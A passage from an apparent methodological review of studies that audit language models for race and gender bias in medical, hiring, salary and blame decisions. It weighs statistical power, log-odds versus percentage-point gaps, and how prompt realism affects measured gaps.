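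The opioid results are much less precise. A 10-point margin is too wide to be reassuring, because disparities in human care can be about that size. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, despite similar pain scores. At a 5-point margin, 68 comparisons of opioid offers and 120 of high doses failed the test. These failures mean that the data can't rule out a difference that large, not that the models treated patients differently. In the first study, which had six cases, the intervals for strong opioids ran from 25 points below the rate for White men to 20 points above it.

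In one of the noisier comparisons, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (with reasoning on) offered opioids to Black men 10.3 points more often than to White men (95% interval 4.0 to 17.7). The width of that interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points. Detecting a 1-point gap would take nearly 4,800 clinical cases instead of 50.

That DeepSeek result is one of the six results favouring Black patients that remained significant after the Holm correction. All six came from prompts that stated race and sex. Four were higher pain ratings and two were higher rates of opioid offers.

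Black patients' average pain ratings were higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations with labels, by a median of 0.03 points, and in 12 of 17 with names, by a median of 0.02. Since models rate pain in whole numbers, a shift of 0.03 would result from rating three in every hundred Black patients one point higher. The 17 results are not independent, because related models probably learned from similar text and all answered the same cases. Young and Matthews suggest that training may teach models to take particular care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

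### Planting a known difference

Researchers can test whether a study is able to detect bias by adding a difference of known size to its data and running the usual analysis. If the analysis misses a large planted difference, a null result from the same study means little. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of four sizes in their triage rankings, here in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
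|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest differences include zero, as the study's precision would predict. With a standard error of about 0.074, the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 and a 27% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The ranking penalty in the aid benchmark was about 0.06 standard deviations, so the check confirms that the analysis works for large differences but not for the size in dispute, as the researchers acknowledge. All four estimates are also slightly too low, though this could be chance with so few results.

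Planting a difference of each size only once gives a single draw. Researchers can get a better check by planting the same difference in hundreds of resampled versions of the data and counting how often the analysis detects it. The size detected 80% of the time is the minimum detectable effect. This method works even when the formula's assumptions fail.

Adding an artificial difference to the model's answers tests only the statistical analysis. It can't show whether the model registered the names, or whether the cases were too clear-cut for any name to matter. To test the whole audit, from prompt to analysis, a researcher could instruct the model to favour one group slightly and check whether the audit detects it. *Minimal But Conditional* tried to provoke bias in three models by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Race and gender effects stayed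 very small, which is more convincing than a null result under a single favourable condition.

### When a small gap matters

The two field experiments found gaps of 3.2 and 2.1 points among human employers, so a 1-point gap is about a third to a half as large. However, the same gap in points matters more when few applicants succeed. If a model approves 51% of one group and 50% of the other, the second group's chances are 2% lower in relative terms, compared with 20% lower if the rates are 5% and 4%.

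For the same reason, a small difference in scores can have large consequences when an employer takes only the highest-scoring applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group's scores are 0.1 standard deviations lower:

| Share of the higher-scoring group selected | Share of the other group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.78 |

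A small gap can also affect many people. If a system screens 500,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, a 1-percentage-point gap means 5,000 fewer of them get an interview. Gaps also accumulate when applicants have to pass several screens. With pass rates of 50% and 49% at each of five independent stages, the second group is 10% less likely to get through all five. Someone who sends twenty applications has an 88% chance of at least one interview if each application has a 10% chance of success, and an 85% chance if each has a 9% chance. These figures assume independent decisions, so they understate the harm to an applicant to whom a widely used model consistently gives low scores.

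American employment regulators have used the four-fifths rule since their 1978 guidelines. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The ratio in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was 0.67, well below the threshold. A gap of 1 percentage point gives a ratio below 0.8 only if the more successful group's selection rate is under 5%.

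The rule is not a strict limit. Smaller differences can count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers. Regulators usually look at the hiring process as a whole, so they would not normally examine a biased screening tool separately if final selection rates were similar.

The rule's future is in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they treat unequal outcomes as discrimination whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The guidelines were still in effect when it issued that opinion in June, but the EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s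 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Employers could still face claims, because the statute itself bans practices with an unjustified unequal effect, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce that ban.

The four-fifths rule is a poor standard for a name-substitution study. It compares the selection rates of real applicants, who may differ in qualifications, which is one reason to tolerate some difference. In a name study the applications are identical except for the name. A model could treat identical applications equally and still fail the rule among real applicants, for example by favouring a school that few Black applicants attended. It could also pass while consistently marking down Black names by a small amount.

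### Whether to dismiss a one-point gap

One reason to dismiss a 1-point gap is that it may not be a group effect. With ten names per group and the spread assumed earlier, the choice of names alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one study in forty. Any class or age difference between the lists would add to the gap.

Even a model with a real gap may leave applicants from the disadvantaged group better off if it replaces recruiters with a larger gap of 3 points. This argument fails if the model only screens applications before passing them to recruiters who still see the names. It also requires measuring the gap among the recruiters being replaced, since a gap measured with newspaper advertisements more than twenty years ago may not describe them.

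The choice of model and the way it is run can matter more to patients than racial differences in its recommendations. In Young and Matthews' audit, one model recommended the high opioid dose for 6% of White men and another for 93%. Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A hospital with limited time should probably investigate these differences first. But they affect patients of every race, so their size does not make unequal treatment acceptable.

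One reason not to dismiss a small effect is that a name is irrelevant to the decision. A lender may have to accept some gap between groups from using income, because income helps predict repayment, but it gains nothing from a model's reaction to names. Where the decision doesn't require the name, hiding it has few drawbacks, so even a small benefit can justify doing so.

A small average effect can also hide a much larger effect on some applicants. If nine applications in ten are so strong or so weak that the name never changes the verdict, a 1-point average gap means a 10-point gap among the borderline applications that remain. A researcher who finds a 1-point gap should test more borderline cases, with new names, before deciding whether the gap is negligible.

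## Short prompts and realistic documents

The prompts in name-substitution studies range from one sentence about a person to a full résumé plus pages about the employer. There are two opposing predictions about how the added detail changes a name effect.

A name may have less effect in a realistic document than in a short prompt. A model with little information about an applicant may use the name to guess their education or experience, which a realistic document would state. Economists call this kind of guessing statistical discrimination and distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, a dislike that better information would not change.

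The second is unmasking, in which a preference that the model otherwise suppresses could affect its answer to a long, ordinary-looking prompt. A bare prompt may resemble the bias tests in the model's training data, and an instruction to be fair can make up much of its text.

Both predictions can hold for the same model, because a realistic document is longer than a short prompt and adds stated qualifications, a named employer, a limit on how many applicants can succeed, and rival candidates.

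### How a gap can shrink while the preference stays the same

A gap in percentage points depends on how often the model says yes to everyone. The odds of approval are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Suppose a model's preference for a name adds 0.2 to the log-odds of approval, which multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The effect on the approval rate depends on the starting point:

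| Approval rate without the preference | With the preference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 80% | 83.0% | 3.0 points |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points |

If a researcher replaces a vague description with a strong résumé and the approval rate rises from 50% to 95%, a 5-point gap between names shrinks to about 1 point, even though the model gives the name the same weight. The gap reappears if a stricter prompt brings the approval rate back to 50%. The change in points matters to applicants, but researchers need the log-odds to tell whether the preference itself has changed.

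This calculation applies to each case separately. Suppose a model approves half of its loan files 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. The average approval rate is 50%, but a log-odds shift of 0.2 in every file raises it by only about 1 point. A log-odds gap calculated from average rates can therefore understate the preference, and the gap can grow without any change in the preference if a new prompt makes more cases borderline.

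### Adding information about the person

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4, now an old model, for advice about people with 40 different names, such as how much to offer someone for a bicycle. They wrote each question in three versions with increasing detail. For the bicycle, the first version gave only the seller's name, the second added the make and model, and the third added an estimated value of $500. They ran each of 14 such questions 100 times per name and version, collecting 168,000 answers.

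When the prompt gave only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested lower offers to Black and female sellers of bicycles and cars. Describing the item reduced these gaps. For a house, however, the description created a racial gap and reversed the gender gap, and some answers were based on the assumption that a White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding an estimated value to the prompt made the offers virtually identical for every group.

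The effect of the estimated value is weaker evidence of shrinkage than it seems. An opening offer for a $500 bicycle is usually some fraction of $500, so the model could take most of its answer from the prompt. It might still rely on stereotypes when a question requires more judgment.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-5.2, act as school counsellors and answer questions on a four-point scale. They tested nine kinds of student description, using labels such as "low-income" or "Asian female" instead of names. They collected 243,000 answers and compared those for labelled students with those for "a student".

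A label changed the answer by an average of 0.19 points in absolute value when descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when they included concrete figures, such as a grade average and an attendance rate. For racial groups, the change fell from 0.15 points when the prompt gave only the label to 0.06 when it also gave middling grades and attendance. For socioeconomic groups, it fell from 0.31 to 0.08.

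Extra text without figures did not always reduce the effect of a label. In college counselling, the label "Asian female" raised the answers by 0.36 points when it stood alone and by 0.46 when the description added only general background, such as how long the student had attended the school.

Some of the reduction may not reflect less bias. If nearly every student with excellent grades gets the top answer, no label can raise it further. Averaging absolute differences also counts noise as bias, and vague descriptions may produce noisier answers. The reduction for students with middling grades is more convincing, because their answers could presumably have moved up or down.

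*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) varied how much of a résumé the model received by cutting 300 real résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content, choosing passages at random. Ten models, all now old, scored the short and full versions with the line "Gender: Male", "Gender: Female" or neither. Cutting a résumé both shortens it and removes qualifications, so this design tests the two changes together.

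The gap mostly favoured women, and it changed significantly with length in only two models. This doesn't show that it was constant in the other eight, since the researchers used a strict threshold of 0.0005 and no equivalence test. The two exceptions also went in opposite directions. According to the fitted equations, lengthening a résumé from 100 to 1,000 words reduces women's advantage in Claude 3 Sonnet from 0.25 to 0.10 places in a ranking of the three versions. In Llama 3 8B, it increases the advantage from 0.01 to 0.10. (Wang and colleagues describe Llama 3 8B as biased against women, but the estimate they cite is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé.)

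### Adding an employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide the best-known evidence of unmasking. They gave models up to 120 real résumés for IT jobs, varied the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When they made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name and text from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

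The table shows the results for race when the employer was Meta and the models answered only yes or no. Positive gaps favour Black candidates, and the log-odds gaps are calculated from the average acceptance rates. In each cell, the first figure is for the simple prompt and the second is for the realistic one.

| Model | Candidates accepted | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | 2.0 → 11.6 | 0.17 → 0.49 |
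| Gemma 3 12B | 86% → 53% | −0.7 → 10.3 | −0.05 → 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 68% | 1.1 → 8.9 | 0.08 → 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | 0.5 → 8.4 | 0.03 → 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | 1.1 → 6.6 | 0.06 → 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% → 83% | 0.5 → 3.8 | 0.07 → 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% → 80% | 0.5 → 2.1 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

Part of the increase in the gap results from lower acceptance rates, since every model accepted fewer candidates once the prompt described Meta. In Gemma 2, the gap more than quadrupled in points but hardly changed in log-odds. In Mistral, the original log-odds gap of 0.17 would have produced a gap of about 4 points at the new acceptance rate, so the lower rate can't explain all 11.6 points.

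In the other models, the log-odds gap also grew, usually several times over, which is evidence for unmasking. Some of this growth could still come from a larger share of borderline résumés. Researchers could check by comparing the probability of a yes under each name for each résumé.

It is also unclear which part of the added text mattered. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description, and the gaps stayed about the same size, so those passages were probably not the cause. But the realistic prompt was also much longer. Adding equally long neutral text, such as details about office hours and parking, would show whether length alone has an effect.

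The race experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi isolated the effect of the employer's wording. It found a penalty for non-White candidates, the opposite of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, but it used much smaller models and labeled race explicitly instead of using names.

Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring audit in which gaps of a few percentage points remained when the district was changed from diverse to predominantly White, and also when the interview transcripts were removed, leaving only the résumés.

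### Whether instructions against bias help

Every prompt in the study by Karvonen and Marks contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement that favouring candidates of any race is wrong. These instructions did not prevent the gaps. But because no prompt omitted them, the study can't show whether they narrowed the gaps or even widened them by causing the models to overcorrect.

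Hoffstedde and colleagues did include that comparison in their Japanese study, which used full résumés. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the preference for women from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations in GPT-4o, and from 0.31 to 0.24 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference rose from 0.07 to 0.13. Removing the name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of the preference.

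### Adding a limit on who can succeed

Karvonen and Marks tested selectivity separately. Their starting prompt included the description of Meta and asked the models for brief reasoning before the verdict. They then added an instruction to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The table compares the prompts with and without that instruction.

| Model | Candidates accepted | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
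|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% → 47% | 0.2 → 7.2 | 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% → 62% | 2.7 → 7.7 | 0.20 → 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 80% → 20% | 3.8 → 4.6 | 0.24 → 0.29 |

Gemini showed almost no preference at first, but greater selectivity seems to have revealed one. GPT-4o's preference stayed about the same size, although the model accepted only a quarter as many candidates.

Karvonen and Marks write that reasoning removed the racial gap until they added the selectivity instruction. That matches the Gemini results, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates under all four anti-bias instructions. GPT-4o's gap fell from 6.6 points with one-word answers to 3.8 with reasoning, mainly because it accepted more people. In log-odds, the gap fell only from 0.27 to 0.24.

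Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict when the name and pronouns changed. Reading the explanations would therefore not have exposed the bias.

### Complete résumés

A gap can remain even when the prompt includes a full résumé. In the matched-résumé study by Keita and colleagues, the average salary estimate was $756 to $2,715 (1.0 to 2.8%) higher for male versions, depending on the model and its assigned role.

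The follow-up separated the name line (name, honorific and pronouns) from the gendered wording. When the models acted as a regular recruiter, a male name line alone added $911 in Mistral, $1,171 in Llama and $1,208 in DeepSeek. The GPT-4o-mini estimate, −$329, was not significant. Male-coded wording added between $824 and $2,059. When the models acted as a senior expert, the name line had a significant effect only in Llama.

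These gaps favour men, while those Karvonen and Marks found favour women. The two studies used different models and questions, one about salary and the other about interviews, so the reversal has no obvious single cause.

Each résumé also had versions for six racial or ethnic groups, and the differences between these varied more from model to model. With the regular recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant in GPT-3.5 and none were in Llama. The versions for different races also listed different affiliations and sometimes a language, so names alone may not explain the differences. Some versions also signalled race more clearly than others. In a separate check, four models recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions almost every time but the White ones only 8% of the time.

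Every prompt included the whole résumé, even when the instructions were to consider only the name, so the study can't show whether the résumé's detail shrank or enlarged the gaps.

*Minimal But Conditional*, published in July 2026, found that race and gender effects stayed very small in three models, even under conditions meant to provoke them. This is evidence against unmasking, at least for those models, although the open-weight model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status.

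The only systematic preference was for candidates who seemed more experienced, and most of that preference was an artefact of how the résumés were built. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. Realistic detail can easily create this kind of confound, because a believable résumé for an older applicant usually lists more years of work.

Realistic résumés contain cues to group membership besides names. *Small Changes, Big Impact (2026)* examines subtle sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. In both Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, were 7.6 points more likely to get an interview than those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

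Universities differ in prestige as well as racial associations, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether race explained the university gap by editing the models' internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between texts about Black and White people in a separate set of examples. During the hiring task, they then moved each model's activity to the midpoint of that difference. This removed most of the university gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race. The same method reduced the gaps between names to below 2.5 points on average.

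### Testing one ingredient at a time

Adding rival candidates to a prompt usually changes the task as well. Rozado (2026) cites a contrast between pairwise choices and separate ratings, in which the pairwise prompt both added a second candidate and asked the model to choose a winner. A researcher could isolate the effect of the second candidate by showing two candidates together and asking for a separate score for each.

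Other parts of the prompt are easier to separate. A researcher can independently vary whether the résumé is short or full, whether the prompt describes the employer, and whether it includes a selectivity instruction, which gives eight prompts. If every name and case appears in all eight, the results show how each part changes the gap and whether its effect depends on the others. Reporting the acceptance rate beside each gap lets readers check how much of a change in the gap follows arithmetically from a change in the acceptance rate.

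## Findings repeated across models and years

Researchers have tested four claims about names on several generations of models: that models favour White names, that newer models favour women, that they favour minority applicants, and that names change salary advice or judgments of blame. The tests had very different safeguards, and some replaced the name with a pronoun or a stated label.

### Models favour White names

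Salinas and colleagues included salary offers in their audit of GPT-4. When the prompt gave little detail, the model offered software developers with White names an average of $83,818 and those with Black names $82,772. The gap was $1,760 among women and $330 among men. But the model offered security guards with Black names $528 more than those with White names. When the prompt included a salary figure, the racial gap in both jobs was $15 or less.

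In another early audit, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem et al., 2024) found that White men always received the highest or second-highest salary of any group. Asian men never received the highest, although they earn the most in the United States. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) also reported bias against women or minorities, according to Lukk's table of audits. But the early evidence was inconsistent. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) describes two résumé-screening audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

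The largest later test is the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, in which only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured White names. Of the nine newer models that favoured Black names, seven still did so after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also compared men with women in thirteen models. The table shows six of them, with positive gaps favouring White names or men:

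| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No gap below half a point was significant after correction. Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women. GPT-3.5 may account for much of that correlation, since Claude 3 Haiku had the strongest preference for women but no detectable racial gap.

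The audit used many names but only one prompt and one run per profile, and it clustered its confidence intervals on job postings, not names. Suppose names within a race typically differ by 1 point and each race has 18 names, about as many as in the original callback experiment. The choice of names alone would then give the gap between races a 95% margin of error of about 0.65 points. The gaps in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but those of 0.6 to 0.7 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 4 might not be.

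Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed after 2023 and suggest that changes in fine-tuning explain the reversal. But they tested only one model from 2023, and other audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with theirs. In the *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 gave slightly higher ratings to women and minority applicants.

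| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Group favoured by race | Group favoured by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Match a résumé to a job category | None detected | None detected |
| Gao and colleagues | Decide on a phone screen | White | Men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applicants for a teaching job | Minorities | Women |
| *JobFair* | Score résumés | Not tested | Women |

The last row relies on a summary by Hoffstedde and colleagues. The GPT-3.5 versions and the tasks both differed. Claude 2.0, another model from 2023, favoured minorities in the audit by Tamkin and colleagues. The preference for White names that Gao and colleagues found may therefore be specific to one version of one model on one task rather than typical of models from 2023.

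One later audit, *FAIRE* (2025), includes results in favour of White applicants. Wen, Patil and colleagues asked five models to rank sets of five résumés, one for each racial group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave White applicants an average rank of 2.0 and Black applicants 2.9, while GPT-4o mini gave Black applicants 1.7 and White applicants 3.2. These results are weak evidence in either direction because the résumés in each set came from different originals and the table of average ranks has no confidence intervals. At least one published figure must also be wrong. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of one man and one woman, their average ranks should add up to 3, but the reported averages are 1.50 and 1.15. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the average scores for Black and White applicants differed by 0.05 points or less in every model.

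The other recent evidence of a preference for White names comes from different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% figure is for embedding models, and Bhetwal and colleagues asked models to fill gaps in sentences rather than judge people. Most of the evidence that chat models favour White names when assessing applicants comes from old models.

### Newer models favour women

Audits have found a preference for women much more consistently, including in older models. Gerszberg and colleagues tested older models on 120 résumés with 25 common names for each gender. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. In *JobFair*, seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. An and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for women.

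In his 2026 report on decisions such as loans, promotions and university admissions, Rozado tested how much of the preference for women depends on stating gender outright. Twenty models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions when the documents included both a gender field and a name. Without the field, they chose her in 54.1%. The preference was significant in ten of the twelve kinds of decision, all except medical triage and organ transplants. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so differences between the documents cannot explain the result.

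The Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues has better safeguards against results that depend on which names were chosen. It used twelve pairs of names matched for popularity and applied a Holm correction, though it ran each prompt only once and its random effects don't allow for a gender gap that varies between pairs. The models favoured women in all four jobs, by between 0.17 standard deviations (nurse) and 0.26 (secretary). They also gave women higher scores for fitting into a Japanese workplace, even though women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models were not just copying the existing pattern of employment.

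A comparison with the audit by Gao and colleagues shows that a model's result can depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 0.31 standard deviations on the Japanese résumés but showed no gender gap in the American phone-screen decisions. Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women in the American audit but not in the Japanese one.

A test with stated gender found an effect in the same direction. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers so that other software can act on them. The models made 70 yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender were varied. Five of the six gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer after a Holm correction, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points on average. Swapping a man for a woman changed the models' top answer in 1 to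 3.5% of cases.

The preference is common across models and countries, but usually small and not universal. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gender gap in any field or answer format they tested, though some intervals were wide.

### Models favour minority applicants

The audit by Gaebler and colleagues is unusually well controlled for its time. They took real applications for teaching jobs, including résumés and interview transcripts, and replaced each applicant's name, college, title and pronouns. They used twenty full names for each combination of race and gender, and chose the college at random so that it wouldn't signal either trait. They tested eleven models from 2024 or earlier and confirmed that most could identify the intended race and gender.

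The models' average ratings differed enough to change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest hiring thresholds. Adding a random effect for each name hardly changed the estimates. Rewording the prompt changed the effects in GPT-3.5 only slightly more than chance would predict.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies, such as whether the person was hireable or intelligent. He used forty first names for each of five groups and applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 2,964 tests. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The advantage for Arab names averaged 7.6 points and was significant in twelve models.

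The same names had the opposite effect on other questions. The models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6.0 points less often than people with White names, significantly so in seven models. They called people with Black names aggressive 1.2 points more often, but that difference was significant in only one model. Törnberg gives some weight to the agreement of 18 of the 19 models on the direction of both differences. Those 18 results are not independent, because every model saw the same biographies and names. A quirk of the name list could push them all the same way, and the analysis has no term for individual names.

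Törnberg also gave the models 15 short introductions in standard English and in African American Vernacular English. The models judged the writer hireable 30.5 points less often when the text was in dialect, and the gap was significant in 14 models. The models therefore seem to favour Black applicants when the cue is a name but penalise them heavily when it is dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the well-known bias against Black names but left the less visible bias against dialect in place. He didn't test this explanation, and the models might also mark down nonstandard English associated with White speakers.

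Other recent tests found smaller advantages, none, or a penalty. When Rozado removed the ethnicity field and left only names, twenty models chose candidates from each ethnic group about equally often. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 contrasts was significant after correction, although Black names received slightly higher ratings in hiring and lending. An and colleagues (2025) found a penalty for Black men. In hiring, recent models that treat Black and White names differently usually favour the Black ones, most strongly in some of the realistic prompts used by Karvonen and Marks. The dialect results show that this preference for Black names doesn't extend to Black people generally.

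### Names change salary advice

Models that prefer to hire women often still recommend lower pay for them. Most of the older models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues did both, but two of them, GPT-4 and Gemini, did not offer women less. The largest pay gap, averaged across industries, was under 3 cents on the dollar. Nghiem and colleagues also found small gender gaps, averaging about 1% or less.

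The best recent test is a preregistered experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026). Born, Curhan and Bowles asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for in a negotiation. The candidates had the same qualifications, and only their first names and matching pronouns signalled gender. All four models recommended significantly more for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used several names for each gender and analysed the results name by name. In an earlier experiment with 6,000 queries, candidates stated their gender, and the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men.

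The Japanese hiring study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave women higher scores than men with the same résumé. One possible reason for the contrast is that answering a salary question partly means estimating what such a person would normally earn, so the model may draw on real pay gaps. Born and colleagues consider the related explanation that models predict what men and women typically want. The models advised women to give higher priority to remote work and parental leave, and men to stock options and relocation assistance. These differences closely matched what 500 American adults associated with caregivers and breadwinners. The prompts included no information about any candidate's family or preferences, so the advice would still be a guess based on gender.

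The gender gap has appeared in several audits, including the résumé study by Keita and colleagues, in which a male name, honorific and pronouns raised some models' estimates. The racial claim has much less support. Born and colleagues used only White names. Tonneau and colleagues tested recent models with Black and White names, but Black users could receive higher or lower salary advice depending on the cue. The early finding that White men receive the highest or second-highest offers has no clear replication in current models.

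### Names change judgments of blame and punishment

Most studies of moral judgment state a person's gender or change pronouns, so they show the effect of gender more than of names. Havinga tested names directly by repeating a 2024 experiment by Fulgu and Capraro in which GPT-4 judged violence for a greater good. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4 rated violence by Amanda against Adam 4.65 points more acceptable than violence by Andrew against Anna. In Havinga's six decision models, the difference ranged from 0.00 to 0.88 points.

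That part of the original result did not replicate, though the test used only one story and four names, and decision models may differ from chat models. When Havinga stated the victim's gender in simpler questions, all six models rated harm to a man as more acceptable than the same harm to a woman. He used ten wordings and listed the rating scale in both directions. He also cites Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), who found a similar disadvantage for men in several of ten models.

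*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found an effect in the same direction in everyday conflicts. It used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o changed the pronouns and other gendered words to make four versions of each post, one for every combination of the narrator's gender and the other person's. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

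Changing a person's gender altered 5 to 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and 64 to 73% of those changes favoured women. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9 to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. These ratios apply to a given post, and the models cleared most narrators whatever their gender, so the average shift in favour of women across all comparisons was only 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

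Many of the individual changes may be noise. Over five runs on each of 150 posts, GPT-5 mini's answers matched its own majority verdict 90 to 93% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an identical post would disagree in roughly 10 to 20% of cases, about as often as the verdict changed with gender (10.7%). But noise can't explain why 3,502 of GPT-5 mini's changes favoured women and only 1,326 went the other way.

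Changing one person's gender can also turn a straight couple into a gay one, so a model might be reacting to sexual orientation rather than gender. The design guards against this by including both male and female narrators. Replacing the other person with a woman had a similar effect whether it made the couple straight or gay.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, found the same preference in longer answers. Ten models responded to 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour in which the narrator said "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In conflicts between partners, answers placed the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. In public conflicts, the gap was only 6 points. But the partner's gender changed along with the narrator's, while the other person's gender in public conflicts was unstated. Given what Sharma and colleagues found, the partner's gender could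 account for much of the difference between the two gaps. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, which often reveal the narrator's gender, so some of the apparent harshness could also come from the scoring.

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) asked nine models whether sentences such as "Ethan deserves a big raise because Ethan brings in lots of clients" were fair. The models called sentences about women fair 2.4 to 14 points more often than sentences about men, but these figures pool names, pronouns and labels, although the study varied names separately. Grok 4 judged sentences fair about 2 points less often when a woman's name replaced "she", but that compares a name with a pronoun, not a woman's name with a man's. The significance tests also treat different versions of the same sentence as independent.

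Rozado found almost no gender gap when models had to choose which of two people should suffer an unfavourable outcome, such as a layoff, eviction or prison sentence. The models chose men in 51.3% of decisions. The difference was significant only in relationship disputes, where models more often blamed the man. Each model made about 1,200 decisions, so the test for each model could reliably detect only a preference of about 54 to 46 or stronger. The scenarios also gave the models two different accounts to compare, and those accounts may have influenced the choices much more than gender did.

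There is less evidence about race. Rozado found no significant differences between ethnic groups in the same kinds of unfavourable decisions, including arrests, deportations and harsher sentences, but he signalled ethnicity with a stated label as well as a name. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) compared stated labels with identities that models had to work out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, models became 4.4 points more likely to switch to a decision that harmed the person described. The researchers conclude that models behave more fairly when a prompt resembles a fairness test. But decisions became less favourable for every racial group, including White people, so the change may simply come from solving a puzzle first.

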